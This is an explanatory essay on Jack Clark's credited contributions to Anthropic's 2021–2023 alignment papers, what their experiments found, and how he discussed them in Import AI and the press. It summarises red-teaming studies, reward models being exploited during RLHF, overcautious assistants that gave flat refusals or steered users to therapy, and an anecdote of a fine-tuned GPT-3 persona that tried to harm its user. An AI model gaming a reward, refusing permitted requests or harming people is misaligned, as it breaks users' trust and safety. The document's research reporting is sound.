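# Jack Clark's part in Anthropic's early alignment papers, 2021 to 2023

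## What the author lists and contribution statements say Clark did

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He led its policy work when it published its first papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to the biography on his website, he was previously a journalist who wrote about distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for *The Register*, *Bloomberg BusinessWeek* and others. He then became policy director of OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. He also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research with about 70,000 readers, and from 2021 to 2024 he sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. In February 2026 the biography gave his title as Head of Policy.

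Anthropic was less than a year old when the first of these papers appeared. Former OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. It had no product on sale yet. Its researchers studied language models, which are programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and that write by repeating such predictions. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) worked with seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known model of the time, had 175 billion.

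A model that predicts text well won't necessarily do what its user wants. Researchers had put considerable effort, much of it speculative, into working out what alignment would require of an AI system. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned system simply as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", or HHH.

- **Helpful** means that the system makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and steers people away from ill-informed plans, such as building a website in assembly language.
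- **Honest** means that it gives accurate information and reports its own confidence correctly, so that statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence turn out right 80 per cent of the time. It should also not pretend to abilities it lacks.
- **Harmless** means that it avoids offensive or discriminatory output, declines to help with dangerous acts like making a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

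The paper conceded that these criteria are partly subjective and can conflict, since fulfilling one user's request may harm someone else. It did not claim to present a system that met them.

### Why the papers have dozens of authors

That first paper has 22 authors, and some of its successors have around 50, mostly because of the engineering involved. Before anyone could test an alignment idea on a model with 52 billion parameters, people had to write the software that spreads training across many machines, keep the computing cluster running, gather the text, and recruit workers to talk to the model. Askell and colleagues credit particular people with each of these jobs and add that much of the technical staff contributed to the training system. At a company this small, counting all such work as authorship puts a large part of the staff on the list, so a person's name there is little evidence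 that they had the ideas or did the experiments.

The contribution statement, where a paper's authors set out who did what, is better evidence than the author list, but it has weaknesses. The authors write it about themselves and give no hours. Some of its terms are vague. For example, "advice" could mean a few remarks on a draft or regular guidance that changed which experiments the team ran. An omission is also hard to interpret, because the authors often add a general line crediting everyone at Anthropic with comments. The statements can still distinguish kinds of work, and the kinds they list for Clark differ a lot from one paper to the next.

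### From advice to experiments

The December 2021 paper's contribution statement lists Clark once, in a line he shares with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. The three "contributed expertise and advice throughout the project". Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, conceived and led it. Amanda Askell developed the idea of defining alignment as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Anthropic's later papers repeated. Clark was not among the six people who wrote the text. Amodei ran the company, which is a reason to think the "advice" was more than nominal, but the line doesn't show how much of it came from Clark.

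Clark had a much larger role in the next paper, two months later. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that large models improve predictably overall, but that their particular abilities arrive unpredictably. The contribution statement begins by naming three writers: Clark, the researcher Deep Ganguli, and Dario Amodei. Clark "conceptualized the first drafts" and constructed the main arguments of Section 3, on the motives that would keep companies and other institutions building such models despite the risks, and Section 4, on policy proposals. The paper lists only his address for correspondence.

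Ganguli ran all the experiments and analyses in Section 2, drew the figures, and helped to frame and write the main arguments. Danny Hernandez compared the computing power that universities and companies use. Kaplan "helped with initial conceptualization", so Clark did not conceive the paper entirely alone, but only Clark is credited with the first drafts. He had already published on the subject. The paper cites two of his papers from 2021, one with Jess Whittlestone on why governments should monitor AI development, and one with Alex Tamkin, Miles Brundage and Ganguli on what large language models can do and how they might affect society. Of all the papers, this is the one whose argument can most reasonably be called partly Clark's own. It is also the furthest from alignment research in the narrow sense, since it proposes no new way of training a model.

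*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in April 2022, turned the HHH criteria into a training method. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between pairs of answers and used those choices to train a preference model, which scores new answers. They then trained the assistant to produce answers that score highly, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Clark "led societal impacts efforts and advised the project, including on various evaluations".

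"Led" probably describes a larger role than the 2021 credit, but the neighbouring entries narrow it. Ganguli designed and ran the societal impact evaluations, in collaboration with Kaplan, and also led the collection of the red-teaming data (conversations in which people try to make a model misbehave). Clark was most likely responsible for an area of work in which Ganguli did the measuring. Yuntao Bai performed most of the RLHF experiments. Kaplan conceived the project, led it and wrote the paper, with help from Bai, Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Near its end, the paper discusses alignment data as a public good and suggests that an independent organisation might create such data. This reads like the work of somebody in policy, but nothing in the contribution statement supports attributing it to Clark.

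He came closest to the laboratory bench in the red-teaming project. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, in order to find and reduce its faults, and Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had paid workers do it on a large scale. The authors credit Clark with four things:

- He was one of six people who designed and executed the experiments. The others were Ganguli, Liane Lovitt, Jackson Kernion, Askell and Ben Mann.
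- With Askell and Kernion he took part in the pilots, trial runs that the team used to improve the design.
- With Lovitt and Ganguli he designed the policy proposals and set out the arguments for and against releasing the data.
- With Lovitt and Nova DasSarma he filtered personal information out of the conversations.

The last item is humble work but more concrete than anything in the earlier credits. DasSarma wrote a search pattern for details such as postal addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers, and the team removed whatever it matched before publishing 38,961 attacks. Publishing the data could help other researchers build safer systems, and the team thought it suited a public benefit corporation, but anyone could also use the data to train a harmful model on purpose.

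It is harder to tell how much of the experimental work Clark did, because the phrase "designed and executed" covers all six people. Ganguli and Lovitt also led the project, analysed the data and drafted the paper. Kernion and Mann built the system that collected the conversations, and Lovitt interviewed specialists about protecting the workers from distress. The pilots are the only experimental task that the statement lists separately for Clark. He appears to have helped run the study without being one of the two people in charge of it.

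### Papers that carry his name and little else

Three other papers list Clark as an author but add almost nothing about what he did. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022) tested whether models can judge the correctness of their own answers. Its contribution statement lists no task for Clark, and he is not among the nine colleagues credited for conversations that shaped the ideas. He is one of seven of the 36 authors, including Lovitt and Hernandez, who have no individual entry, and a general line about "miscellaneous contributions and suggestions" presumably covers them all. A person could therefore be an author of an Anthropic paper without having a specific contribution recorded.

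*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, February 2023) examined whether models give less biased answers when simply asked to. Clark is one of its 49 authors. He is also one of 25 authors listed on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 study of the internal workings of language models, according to the citation in Ganguli and colleagues' *Predictability and Surprise*. The author lists alone are not grounds for attributing any of the research in either paper to him.

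The order of the names does carry some information, as long as one compares several lists.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Clark's place | Authors for correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant* | December 2021 | 22 | 19th | Kaplan |
| Ganguli and colleagues, *Predictability and Surprise* | February 2022 | 30 | last | Clark |
| Bai and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | April 2022 | 31 | 27th | Bai, Kaplan |
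| Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* | July 2022 | 36 | 31st | Kadavath, Kaplan |
| Ganguli and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models* | 2022 | 36 | last | Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion, Kaplan, Clark |
| Ganguli and colleagues, *Moral Self-Correction* | February 2023 | 49 | 47th | Ganguli, Askell |

Anthropic's early author lists tend to end with a group of senior people in alphabetical order. In the papers where Clark is 19th, 27th and 31st, he comes directly after Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, where the alphabet puts him, so those positions don't indicate anything about his role. He comes last in two papers, and in both he was deliberately placed outside the alphabetical order. *Predictability and Surprise* lists Dario Amodei and Clark after an alphabetical run that ends at Olah, and the red-teaming paper lists Kaplan and Clark after a similar run. In many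 sciences the last place goes to the senior person behind a project. Neither paper explains what last place meant at Anthropic, but these are also the two papers in which his credits are most substantial and the only two that give him as a contact, so that convention fits.

Neither *Predictability and Surprise* nor the red-teaming paper lists Clark as a core contributor. The first gives that label to Ganguli, Hernandez and Lovitt, although Clark conceived the first drafts and helped to write the paper. The second lists eleven authors above a line that marks off the core group, and of the six people who designed and ran the experiments, Clark is the only one below it. The label may reflect time spent, which would suggest that Clark, who had a policy job, gave these projects a smaller part of his week than the researchers did. This is a guess, because neither paper defines the term by time.

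### The Constitutional AI paper

Clark is not an author of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which introduced the training method for which Anthropic became best known. In this method, a model judges answers against a short list of written principles, and its judgements replace human labels of what is harmful. Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with Bai, Askell and Kadavath, and carried out some of the first experiments. Bai took the method further, and designed and ran most of the paper's experiments. Askell helped develop the initial experiments, and Sandipan Kundu worked on harmlessness scores and automatic prompt generation. Bai and Kaplan drafted the text.

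Clark has no entry in the contribution statement either, and the authors do not thank him in the acknowledgments. The list of about 50 authors includes Dario Amodei, Brown, McCandlish, Olah and Kaplan, the senior colleagues Clark usually appears with, as well as Ganguli and Lovitt, who worked with him on red teaming. His absence from such a long list is therefore better evidence than his presence on some of the others. It shows that founders were not automatically listed on every paper, and it leaves no documentary basis for crediting him with a share in the method.

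Clark's name does appear in the bibliography, where Bai and colleagues cite four earlier papers he co-authored. One of them, the red-teaming study, was the source of a significant share of the prompts they used to provoke harmful answers.

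## What the experiments found

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic's researchers tried several ways of turning a language model into a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, each building on the one before. They first showed a model examples, then trained it on people's choices, and finally had a model make many of those choices. The models are long obsolete, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Other researchers still use the methods and some of the data, but have found faults in both.

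### Fourteen invented conversations

A plain language model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a transcript in which an assistant answers politely and accurately, the most probable continuation is another polite and accurate answer. Askell and colleagues relied on this for their simplest method. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, and the team put this prompt in front of whatever the user typed. They wrote it quickly, before they had any tests to tune it to. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in these conversations, but the prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

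The team then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which one a model favoured. The prompt improved the results, especially in larger models. The models did best on honesty, even though they readily made things up in conversation. The researchers admitted that their honesty questions partly measured general ability.

A long prompt uses up part of the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Training the model on the prompt's 14 conversations would free that space, but it wouldn't have the same effect as showing them. For example, a model that has just processed the numbers 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64, whereas a model whose training included that list has no particular reason to begin a new text with 64. The researchers instead used a method called context distillation. They ran the original model, with the prompt,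 over a large body of ordinary text and recorded the probabilities it gave for each next word. They then trained a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. On many tests the copy did about as well as the prompted model, though crowdworkers preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time.

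The team also looked for an alignment tax, a loss of ability caused by trying to improve a model's behaviour. The prompt lowered small models' scores on two tests of Python programming and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. It slightly lowered the scores of models of every size on a test of predicting missing words. The researchers warned that interventions stronger than a prompt might reduce ability more.

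The researchers' most encouraging safety result was that the prompt reduced toxic language. When the text to be continued was itself toxic, the reduction was greater in large models. But the researchers rephrased each test item as a request for a non-toxic completion for the prompted models, while they gave the plain models only the bare text. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from that request rather than from the 14 conversations in the prompt.

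### Scores instead of examples

Prompting may only teach a model to imitate the text it has already learned from. The researchers therefore compared two kinds of further training. In imitation learning, a model trains on good answers alone. In ranked preference modelling, it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and learns to give each answer a score, r. For every pair, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

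`loss = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))`

Suppose the preference model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1. With this one-point gap, the predicted probability that a person would choose the better answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, log(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.31, and it falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1. If the two scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of 2 means that an answer is better than one with a score of 1, not that it is good.

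Preference modelling clearly beat imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as judging summaries, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as whether code passes its tests. This makes sense because a model that can only imitate must either train on the few best examples or copy mediocre ones too. Askell and colleagues also found that they could use fewer expensive human judgements by first training the preference model on millions of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

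The human judgements already looked unreliable. In some 6,000 head-to-head comparisons, crowdworkers' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers thought that the two largest models differed in capability, but that the workers, who had brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, couldn't see the difference.

### Training against the scores

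Bai and colleagues gathered the choices for RLHF by having crowdworkers talk to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers did not define "helpful" or "harmful" because they hoped that people's own intuitions would produce more varied data. When the team reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had supplied some 80 per cent of the comparisons.

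After a preference model had learned from these choices, the training algorithm adjusted the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team used about half a million prompts, most of them written by a language model, and added a small penalty to limit how far the assistant changed from its starting point.

This process also rewards the preference model's mistakes. To see how soon that becomes a problem, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained assistants against the first model and scored them with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model rated the assistants more highly than the second did, which suggests that training had begun to exploit the first model's quirks.

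The team's remedy was to keep collecting data. For about five weeks, it had crowdworkers compare the improved answers from its newest assistants, and roughly every week it trained new preference models and assistants. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained partly on the fresher comparisons.

On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, RLHF made small models worse. Almost all the preference comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small ones at a disadvantage. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when they answered without worked examples and did about as well as before when given some. The authors' answer to whether alignment training compromises large models' ability was "an almost-categorical no", which is strong wording for results from a handful of benchmarks. The gain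 in programming was modest, and simply prompting a code model did slightly better than RLHF.

Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose good assistant replies, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers advised caution about this result because many of the writers' questions were easy and not very realistic. They expected their models to fall well short of a capable human assistant in real use.

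They also worried that their methods made models aligned only "on the surface". After RLHF the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases still closely tracked those of the underlying language models. Honesty was also a weak point. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, and the researchers warned that training can't penalise errors too subtle for the raters to notice.

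### What the choices taught

The clearest drawback of training for harmlessness was that it made assistants less helpful. A preference model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their own instructions. Workers in the harmful task always picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it, so the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. The team had wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains its objection and tries to change the user's mind.

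*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a later outside audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), examined about 4,200 of the replies marked as the harmless choice in the released data. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, in that the assistant refused or explained the harm. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, but the worker had judged the other reply worse.

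These figures don't show that the workers chose wrongly, because a preference model learns from the difference between two answers, and the less harmful of two harmful answers is still the better one. The risk is greater for people who use the data differently. Chehbouni and colleagues trained their own models to imitate the chosen replies, which Bai and colleagues did not do, and then trained them on the comparisons. The resulting models were more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness conversations than in the helpfulness ones, which could teach a model to associate them with danger. But the audit's models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to larger ones.

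The choices were also unreliable. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a preference model on all the human choices and found that its predictions differed from 25 per cent of them. Reversing those choices improved later training overall, so many were probably mistakes.

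Disagreements between raters are probably not all errors. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples in two newer preference datasets, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The rest reflects real differences of opinion, which a dataset with one label per comparison can't record. Raters also contradict themselves. In one dataset analysed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated, and in another dataset on about a third.

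Clearer instructions seem to help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that preference models improve substantially when the data is verified and the raters follow a clear protocol. This counts against the 2022 decision to leave the main terms undefined, at least if the aim is an accurate preference model. Researchers still use the 2022 data, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) includes it as a standard benchmark for alignment research.

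### Two measures of harm

The red-teaming experiment, which Clark helped to design and run, tested whether any of these methods held up against people trying to defeat them. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made the 38,961 published attacks on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant;
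- a model with the 14-conversation HHH prompt;
- a model with rejection sampling, which generates 16 replies and keeps the two that a preference model scores as least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

The workers didn't know which type they had. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used a preference model to score the assistant's replies for harmlessness and recorded the lowest score in each conversation.

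The two measures gave different results for RLHF. By the preference model's scores, RLHF models became less harmful as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The scores are the weaker evidence, because RLHF had trained the models to maximise the same kind of score that the researchers then used to assess them, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. The improvement could be real, but the workers' ratings, which didn't have this problem, didn't show it.

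Rejection sampling made models hard to attack on both measures, although Ganguli and colleagues thought it often worked by making the models evasive. The HHH prompt gave no clear protection on either measure, which was surprising after the 2021 toxicity result. They suggested that the fixed test items used in 2021 were less demanding than a person who adapts to each reply.

The researchers tested how far people agree on what counts as a successful attack by having three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts and comparing their ratings with those of the workers who had carried out the attacks. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.32. Kappa is agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters would agree half the time by luck, a kappa of 0.32 would correspond to agreement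 in 66 per cent of cases. The five-point scale lowered the figure somewhat, because a 3 and a 4 count as complete disagreement under this measure. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49, which is still not high.

Automated judges haven't removed the difficulty. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They applied eight automated evaluators from this literature to identical outputs from two models. For one type of attack, the success rates based on human labels were nearly equal, at 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other. One evaluator rated the first model more than twice as vulnerable as the second, and another rated them the reverse. A single person produced the human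 labels, so they aren't a perfect standard either.

However, large differences remained when the evaluator changed. All eight evaluators found one type of attack far more successful than the other. By that reasoning, the 2022 result for rejection sampling, on which two different measures agreed, is more reliable than the claim that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger.

### A model in place of the raters

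Bai and colleagues began the successor method, Constitutional AI, with an assistant trained only to be helpful. They gave it prompts from the red-teaming work, then had it criticise its answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrite it, repeating this several times. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, though the criticisms were often inaccurate. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

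In the second stage, this model produced pairs of answers, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. These AI choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, trained a preference model. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human choices about harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers whose choices trained the older type of assistant had received no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. The researchers say the new instruction probably lowered the older assistant's harmlessness score. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Constitutional AI reduced evasiveness than that it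 reduced harm.

A model's choice does not settle what is harmful either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several language models labelled the same conversations for safety, and any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the samples. Even models from the same family disagreed. Earlier studies had found more disagreement among people, so AI labels may well be more consistent than the crowdworkers' choices of 2022, but switching to a different labelling model could still change a substantial share of the labels.

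## How Clark described the research in his newsletter and to the press

Clark rarely mentioned his Anthropic colleagues' papers in Import AI, his weekly newsletter, though much of the research he covered there was close to theirs. In the twenty issues from January 2022 to *Import AI 299* that August, he cited two of their papers, in one sentence each.

### Two sentences in twenty issues

A paper from Anthropic would have fitted easily into the newsletter's regular format. In *Import AI 289* (about April 2022), Clark covered a US ruling on copyright in AI art, a government report on measuring bias and a new Google tool for summarising documents, among other things. Most items end with a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where he gives his own view, and each issue closes with a short story he wrote.

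Clark first cited *A General Language Assistant* in issue 280, about a month after it appeared, in an item about work at Caltech and Berkeley. Researchers there had found that larger reinforcement learning agents could earn more of the reward they were trained on while doing worse at what their designers wanted. Clark drew a parallel with language models, writing that a bigger one will "generate more toxic text (rather than less), without interventions", and referred readers to the assistant paper. He didn't say that he was one of its authors or that it came from his company.

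This was a gloomy use of the paper, because Askell and colleagues had also found that their 14-conversation prompt reduced toxic language. Clark hinted at this only with the phrase "without interventions". He undersold his colleagues' result, though he also avoided its weak point, which was that the prompted models received differently worded requests. In issue 296, around July, he listed the "potential for toxic outputs" among the bad traits that grow with a model's size, this time without the qualification or a citation of the paper.

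The second citation came in issue 294, around May 2022, when Facebook released a language model with 30 billion parameters and offered researchers a copy. Clark read the release as a reaction to companies that sell or restrict access to their models. He added in brackets that *Predictability and Surprise*, which had come out that February, contained more of his thinking on "this brinksmanship". This time he disclosed his authorship, and the remark fits the contribution statement, which credits him with the arguments about companies' motives. He did not mention Anthropic, his 29 co-authors or the "counterintuitive property" of large models described at the start of the paper's abstract. He had not run an item on the paper when it came out.

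Clark ran no item on *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* either, in April 2022 or the following four months, although its subject came up several times. In March he listed "learning from human preferences" among the advances that could give everyone on the planet a personal teacher. In issue 292, from late April, he mentioned training with human feedback in passing, in an item about the Israeli company AI21 Labs, as one way developers were trying to constrain their models.

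He wrote about the idea at greatest length in fiction. In "Moral Governor", a story from February 2022, an AI system sends advice to people's phones about what to eat, say and avoid. The advice improves as people follow it. Crime and poverty have fallen, but on some days the narrator can't work out "if we're being helped or controlled". Clark named reinforcement learning from human feedback first among the story's inspirations, followed by moral dogma, religion and the thought that AI could benefit authoritarians as much as democracies. The story, which is not a claim about Anthropic's models, raises the political question of who gets to decide what the system encourages. Crowdworkers' ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness can't answer that question.

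In issue 292, Clark also commented more directly on how far people can rely on such training. An artist had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about a hundred pages describing an imaginary childhood friend, and had connected the result to a microwave oven. The "friend" asked him to put his head inside, and when he pretended to, it switched the oven on. Clark wrote that developers typically put many controls on a model, but anyone who can fine-tune it and run it themselves can "shapeshift all of this stuff into irrelevance". In the same month, Bai and colleagues were worrying that their methods might align models only "on the surface", whereas Clark's point was that even thorough training is little protection if somebody else can train the model again.

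He never explained why he passed over the RLHF paper. He was willing to promote his own projects, and advertised the AI Index, an annual report that he co-chaired, and an AI auditing competition that he had helped to launch. Neither was Anthropic's, so he may have been trying to keep his employer's business out of the newsletter. But he covered Google's research on the same subject in detail. In January 2022 he wrote a long item on LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, with sample answers, the amount of computing it had used and a remark that making a language model safe takes a lot of humans. As a result, someone who relied on Import AI that year up to August would have learned more about how Google trained an assistant than about how Anthropic did.

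### The argument of "Predictability and Surprise"

Clark gave his readers the main ideas of *Predictability and Surprise*, usually without naming the paper. In February 2022, the month the paper came out, he wrote that models "display qualitatively different performance traits at larger scales". He therefore expected people to find unknown abilities in a 20-billion-parameter model that an open-source group, Eleuther AI, was about to release. In April he covered both halves of the paper's argument in an item on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. He wrote that its performance on a deliberately hard benchmark rose steadily with size, but that some abilities, such as reasoning, improved in sudden jumps.

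Clark also returned to the political half of the paper. In March 2022 he called it dangerous that a "tiny number of private companies" kept the practical knowledge of training large models to themselves, and warned that universities would become irrelevant at the frontier. In August he noted that few universities had tried to reproduce the latest code-writing models, because they lacked the computers and the technical skill.

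In *Import AI 320* (March 2023), Clark described the appearance of Facebook's LLaMA models on file-sharing networks as a "lab leak". In the previous issue he had explained why some people want to limit the spread of such models. They argue that the models have "broadly unknown capabilities", so the more of them circulate, the more likely it is that someone will discover a dangerous capability. Clark did not say that the release was necessarily bad, and he expected it to produce a lot of good science.

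Later that month he made the same argument about OpenAI's GPT-4, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Clark wrote that people would discover the range of the model's abilities together over the coming years, and that this meant "we don't know the full extent of plausible misuses or harms". None of these remarks goes further than the 2022 paper, and the GPT-4 passage nearly restates it.

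However, Clark tended to write about AI companies as if he were an outsider. In February 2023 he complained that "we're stuck with corporations" that build extraordinary systems and then find them too risky to release. In the same passage, which Willison also copied, he wrote that the future was "locked up in a datacenter" and in the hands of small groups who knew their own power and were afraid to use it. He was writing about a Google music generator, but by then he had spent about two years at Anthropic, which experimented on large models of its own.

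### What readers could know of his interest

Clark identifies himself as a co-founder of Anthropic on the newsletter's current About page, but that wording is recent and doesn't show what readers saw in 2022. His disclosures in the issues themselves were inconsistent.

In issue 286, from early 2022, Clark recommended an essay on AI consciousness by "my colleague, Amanda Askell", and promised views "from the inside of a lab", but he didn't name the lab. Later in the issue, he listed Anthropic among several new AI safety companies without indicating that he had helped found it. He did the same in April. Later that month, he announced his appointment to the US government's advisory committee on AI and told readers he would be "keeping my dayjob at Anthropic".

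The most questionable case is an item from that summer about a researcher's argument that alignment was attracting too much money, some of which would do more good in American chip factories. Clark disagreed because he thought the two kinds of funding came from different sources and both were needed. He introduced himself as someone who works "at the intersection of AI capabilities, policy, and alignment", which is accurate, but he didn't mention that he had co-founded a company whose business depended on such funding. His clearest disclosure came in March 2023, in an item on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, where he wrote, "I work at a place that influences AI timelines (Anthropic)", and listed his policy roles.

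Clark was sometimes scrupulous about disclosing his connections. Before wishing the startup Adept well in May 2022, he printed a "bias alert" because he had worked at OpenAI with one of the people involved. A similar note would have been enough in issue 280. Regular readers could have known about his job by late April 2022 at the latest, so he wasn't hiding it, but someone who came across a single item often couldn't have known. The omissions would matter more if he had praised Anthropic's research in the newsletter, but he hardly did so in these issues.

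Clark also said little in public about his own policy team. When Anthropic published a long statement of its views on AI safety in 2023, a reader in an online forum asked why it didn't say more about the team. A colleague posted a reply for Clark, who was ill. Clark wrote that he had helped edit parts of the statement and hadn't found an elegant way to fit policy in. He conceded that the team hadn't "spent much time publicly explaining what we're up to", and said he hoped to write a long account that year.

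### Writing down the values

Clark spoke more freely to the press. In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles, or "constitution", that it used to train Claude, and he gave an interview to Stephen Nellis of Reuters. Clark predicted that within a few months politicians would be "quite focused on what the values are of different AI systems". He said methods like Constitutional AI would help with that discussion "because we can just write down the values". He was speaking as a founder of Anthropic, and "we" refers to the company; his colleagues had developed the method.

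Clark had already discussed the issue behind this prediction in his newsletter. Three months earlier, the head of Gab, a right-wing social network, had called on Christians to build their own language models because he considered the existing ones biased against them. Clark saw this as an early sign of "vast culture wars to come". He partly blamed the AI companies, which he thought had all adopted "a kind of leftist/neoliberal/'woke' ideology" for their public models, for commercial reasons and because of their employees' politics. He named the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Facebook as examples. In the Reuters interview, he presented Anthropic's method as a way to help with the same dispute.

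The offer has some merit, because a constitution can be quoted and disputed. The crowdworkers whose choices trained Anthropic's earlier assistant had no definition of "harmful" to follow, so a politician who wanted to know what values they had taught it would have had no document to read. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic gave 'Claude' a set of written moral values*, one of Claude's principles was to prefer the response that "most discourages and opposes torture, slavery, cruelty". Another was to prefer the answer least likely to offend any non-Western cultural tradition, which people could easily object to.

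The word "just" is misleading, because writing down the values a model should have doesn't show that training has produced them. In Constitutional AI, the principles reach the assistant only through a model's judgements, which can be wrong. Anthropic was more careful in its announcement than Clark was. As ETCentric reported in *Anthropic Shares Details of Constitutional AI Used on Claude*, the company admitted that the result was imperfect and claimed only that it made a system's values "easier to understand and easier to adjust as needed".

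Bai and colleagues made a strong claim in their abstract, writing that their methods "make it possible to control AI behavior more precisely". Clark said only that the approach would help a political discussion. His remark is reasonable and even modest as a statement about public debate. It overstates the research if politicians take it to mean that they can learn how a model will behave by reading its constitution, and a short quotation in a news story does little to prevent that misreading.

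Nellis also reported Clark as saying that Anthropic could modify a constitution to balance useful answers with being "reliably inoffensive". The phrase is Nellis's paraphrase, so it would be unfair to hold Clark to the word "reliably". Being inoffensive is also a different aim from the paper's. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that answers harmful requests by explaining its objections, which may well offend the person asking.

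### A carmaker's warning

By 2025 Clark was writing more bluntly about how little the companies could promise. In an item that April called "DeepMind gazes into the AGI future", an extract of which Willison published, he asked readers to imagine that Ford sold cars with a warning that they might sometimes harm people. In his example, when the company is asked what this means, it says it can't rule out a car deciding to drive into crowds, and adds that "this is a long-term research challenge".

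Clark didn't mention RLHF, Constitutional AI or any of the early papers in this passage, so he wasn't judging them in particular. But Anthropic was by then selling models trained with methods descended from that work, and the comparison applies to its products as much as to DeepMind's. The passage is also hard to reconcile with an easy reading of the Reuters remark, because a written constitution is like Ford stating how it wants its cars to behave, and the warning is about what the cars might do anyway.

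In a note on Clark's interview with *Politico*, Willison wrote that he tends to ignore statements with so much hype about the future, especially from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence US policy. He took Clark more seriously than many other sources because of Clark's newsletter, which he called excellent.

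## How the papers' proposals reappear in Anthropic's policy positions

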